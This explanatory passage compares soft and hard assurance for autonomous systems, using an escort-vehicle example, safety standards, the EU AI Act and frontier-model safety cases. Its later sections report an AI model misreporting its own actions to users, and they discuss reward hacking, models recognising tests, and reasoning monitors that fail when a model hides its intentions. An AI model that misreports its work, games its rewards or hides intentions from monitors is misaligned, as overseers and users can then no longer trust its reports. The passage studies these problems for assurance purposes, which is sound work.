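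A designer could prevent this by displaying the proof's conditions with its result, as with a conformal guarantee: "Risk of capture below 5% for pursuers up to 60 km/h. Latest estimate: at least 75 km/h. This limit does not apply." The message turns a hard assurance into a soft one, which affects the supervisor's belief that the situation is normal. The message can also be wrong, for example if the second detection was a false alarm and the proof still applies.

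### Cases that change during operation

The vehicle could also redo the proof for the new speed. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) developed ENTRUST, a method for software that adjusts itself when its workload changes or a component fails. ENTRUST uses modelling and verification both before deployment and while the software runs. Engineers prepare the parts of the assurance case that won't change, and the results of the later checks complete it. Calinescu and colleagues used it on systems for ocean monitoring and online finance.

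Applied to the escort vehicle, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Sensor data change the pursuer's top speed in the model from 60 to 75 km/h.
2. The model checker recalculates the risk for each route, and finds 32% for the planned route and 4.5% for the southern road, which takes 20 minutes longer.
3. The planner rejects every route above the 5% limit and takes the fastest of the rest, which here is the southern road.
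4. The new result replaces the old one in the assurance case.

If no route met the limit, the vehicle would fall back on an action that engineers had already shown to be safe, such as staying at the base.

An update can correct a number in the model but not a mistake in its structure. If there are two pursuers and the model allows for only one, rechecking will produce a new proof as misleading as the old one. Checking also takes time, and a pursuer at 75 km/h covers 625 metres in 30 seconds. No outside reviewer can examine the new evidence before the vehicle acts on it, so a certifier has to approve the method that produces the evidence instead of each result.

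### UL 4600

UL 4600, which the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires developers to write a safety case and lists topics the case must cover, but it does not set a pass mark, such as a number of test miles, or prescribe a technology. This lets developers use new methods, but reviewers need more skill than they would to check a vehicle against a fixed list of tests.

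The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the safety case hold in service. The developer of a driverless escort vehicle might claim that the pursuer exceeds 60 km/h on at most 1% of missions, and count how often this happens. If it happened on 4 of the first 50 missions, the developer would have to revise the case. This would make later missions safer but would not help anyone on the missions that revealed the problem.

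The escort vehicle in its original form would fall outside the standard because a person supervises it. Soft assurances still matter for a vehicle with no supervisor, because a passenger decides whether to get in and a pedestrian decides whether to step out in front of it.

### Soft and hard assurance compared

| | Soft assurance | Hard assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The person using or supervising the system | Engineers, certifiers and regulators |
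| Timing | Mostly during use | Mostly before deployment, and again after major changes |
| Object of the claim | Usually this system on this task | All use of the system within stated conditions |
| Evidence | The agent's estimates, explanations and behaviour | Proofs, tests, records and reviews |
| Test of success | Users rely on the system when this gives the better result | The evidence supports the claim, and the claim holds in service |
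| Typical failure | A convincing signal that does not reflect performance | A sound argument whose assumptions no longer hold |

A system can have one kind of assurance without the other. Suppose a certified planner escapes on 95% of missions, while supervisors who drive by hand escape on 80%. If the supervisors dislike the planner and use it on only one mission in ten, they will escape on 81.5% of missions, so the certificate will have helped them very little. Now suppose an uncertified planner escapes on 60% of missions but has a polished display, and supervisors use it on 95% of missions. They will escape on 61%, although they could have escaped on 80% by always driving by hand.

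A regulator can prevent people from relying on a bad planner by refusing to approve it, even if users never learn to judge it. The guide robot that people followed in the mock fire was like this uncertified planner. No certificate can force supervisors to use a good planner, so getting them to use one requires a better signal or better training.

### Certificates that users see

A certificate can affect a user's trust even if the user understands none of it. In McKnight and Chervany's model, it would do so through structural assurance, the belief that rules, guarantees and contracts make success likely. Israelsen and Ahmed's framework does not include this belief among the targets of assurances, although it is the one a certificate is most likely to change.

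How far a certificate should raise trust depends on how strict the issuing authority is, which users may not be able to tell from the certificate. Suppose half of all planners are good. If a strict authority approves 90% of good planners and 5% of bad ones, its certificate raises the chance that a planner is good from 50% to 95%. If a lax authority approves 95% of good planners and 60% of bad ones, its certificate raises the chance to only 61%.

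A certificate may also raise trust in things it does not cover. A supervisor who sees that an authority has approved the vehicle's brakes may start to trust its route planning. A label listing the certified function and the conditions in which the certificate applies would make this mistake less likely.

### Transparency levels for different people

Israelsen and Ahmed cite work by Lacher and colleagues showing that engineers, operators and passengers trust transport systems at different levels. IEEE 7001, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE, sets transparency levels separately for users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert advisers in disputes. Level 0 means no transparency. For users, the other levels are roughly:

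| Level | What users get | Example from the escort vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with example situations | A manual that describes how the vehicle reacts to alarms |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulator |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | "Why did you turn back?" |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation | "What would you do if the bridge were closed?" |
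| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | More detail for a new supervisor, and less as they gain experience |

An assessor can check each level, so the standard lets engineers verify a soft assurance. Level 5 is close to a tutoring assurance. But a vehicle could answer every question and still leave its supervisor worse at spotting bad plans, as happened to people who read convincing arguments for a system's wrong answers. The level describes what the system provides, so a designer still has to measure misuse and disuse to find out what users do with it.

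### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some providers to build in soft assurances as part of certification. Its rules for high-risk systems apply to software including hiring and credit-scoring tools, so they would cover a program that ranks job applicants. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover the escort vehicle.

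Before selling such a program, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring software do this themselves, so a recruiter who assumes that someone independent has checked the program may be wrong. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that this does not automatically involve a notified body.

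The provider must also give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions that state its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Deployers must follow these instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

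Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The awareness requirement is also weak if a sentence in a manual can meet it. The drone experiment suggests that a warning at the moment of a mistake works better than information always on display.

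*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a recruiter has a button for rejecting the program's ranking, but only an experiment can show whether recruiters press it at the right times.

Testing whether a display reduces misuse can take many reviews. Suppose a provider wants to show that a new display cuts the misuse rate from 60% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard calculation requires about 95 unsound recommendations per display. If one recommendation in 20 is unsound, people would have to review about 1,900 recommendations with each display. The provider could shorten the test by adding more unsound recommendations, but reviewers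 who meet errors often may become more alert than they would be at work.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Providers can also keep selling a system without certification if it was on the market before its deadline, until they significantly change its design, so in 2029 a recruiter could be using one program that has passed an assessment and another that never needed one. A system that keeps learning after its assessment does not need another if the provider planned the changes and documented them in the original assessment. A certifier would have to treat ENTRUST similarly, by approving the method of change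 in advance.

Two other amendments affect users' ability to judge a machine. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Machinery, including many robots, now falls mainly under its own EU law. The European Commission must add requirements reflecting those of the AI Act, to apply by 2 August 2028. The rules on overseeing factory robots will depend on how the Commission writes these requirements.

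### "AI assurance" in the United Kingdom

The UK government uses "AI assurance" more broadly than Israelsen and Ahmed use either of their terms. In *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The methods include risk assessments, bias audits, conformity assessments and formal verification.

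Most of these methods produce hard assurance. Communicating their results has an aim closer to that of soft assurance, but the audience is different. A hospital manager may use an audit to decide whether to buy a diagnostic system, while a doctor needs to know whether to believe its diagnosis of a particular patient. An audit report helps the doctor only if it covers similar patients and someone makes the relevant result easy to see.

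### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also started to adopt safety cases. These models have no defined operating setting like the escort vehicle's road network. People use them for programming, medical questions and much else, and they may gain abilities in training that nobody specified.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does well. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

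The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and run live monitoring that can pause training. They should also track whether models recognise tests, since good behaviour is weak evidence if the model knows it is being tested. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use of the finished model.

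In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own employees, and another before public release. These safety cases are not necessarily as strong as those in aviation, where an outside authority decides whether an aircraft may fly. OpenAI's reviews may go to its own Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing of frontier models still takes place inside the companies that develop them.

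Outside scrutiny may increase. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. He thinks OpenAI's September proposal would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out fully, but he isn't sure it would be enough.

The argument in an assurance case needs as much attention as the evidence. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that others can still prevent harm if one fails. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of a model's harmful actions. If they fail independently, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the model finds a method that defeats all three layers and uses it in 2% of its attempts, at least 20 in 1,000 get through. The assurance case therefore has to show that the layers don't share a weakness, which measuring each one separately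 cannot do.

Some of the evidence comes from the model itself. Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to cheat, which works only if the model writes its intentions down. OpenAI tests separately whether models do so. Explanations to users have the same weakness, because they can also leave out the model's intentions.

### Permission to operate and reliance on the day

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the view that user-facing signals can't replace certification. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. Users could not have discovered this from the model's reports alone. OpenAI found it through internal tests, which are not certification but similarly check the system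 before people depend on it.

Users are also unlikely to notice rare failures. If a vehicle has a fatal fault on one mission in 1,000, a supervisor who has watched 100 missions has about a 90% chance of never having seen it. Pedestrians and passengers face the risk too, and they may never see the supervisor's display. Someone with the power to keep the vehicle off the road therefore has to look for such faults before it is deployed.

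But a certificate is not enough for the supervisor to decide what to do on a given day. A certified 5% limit on the risk of capture does not account for the pursuer having just driven past at 75 km/h, or for an experienced supervisor's ability to drive the convoy out by hand. The certificate may also be out of date. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, and at that pace a safety case for one model is weak evidence about the next unless someone shows that the relevant parts are unchanged.

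How much each kind matters depends on how much the user can do. A passenger in a driverless car at 100 km/h can't usefully act on a confidence report, so safety must depend almost entirely on hard assurance. A doctor with time to order another test can use a warning that the system is unsure. When a person has some time and some knowledge that the machine lacks, as with the escort vehicle, a certifier should test the signals along with the planner. The assurance case would then need a sub-claim that supervisors reject unsound plans often enough, with their measured misuse rate as evidence.
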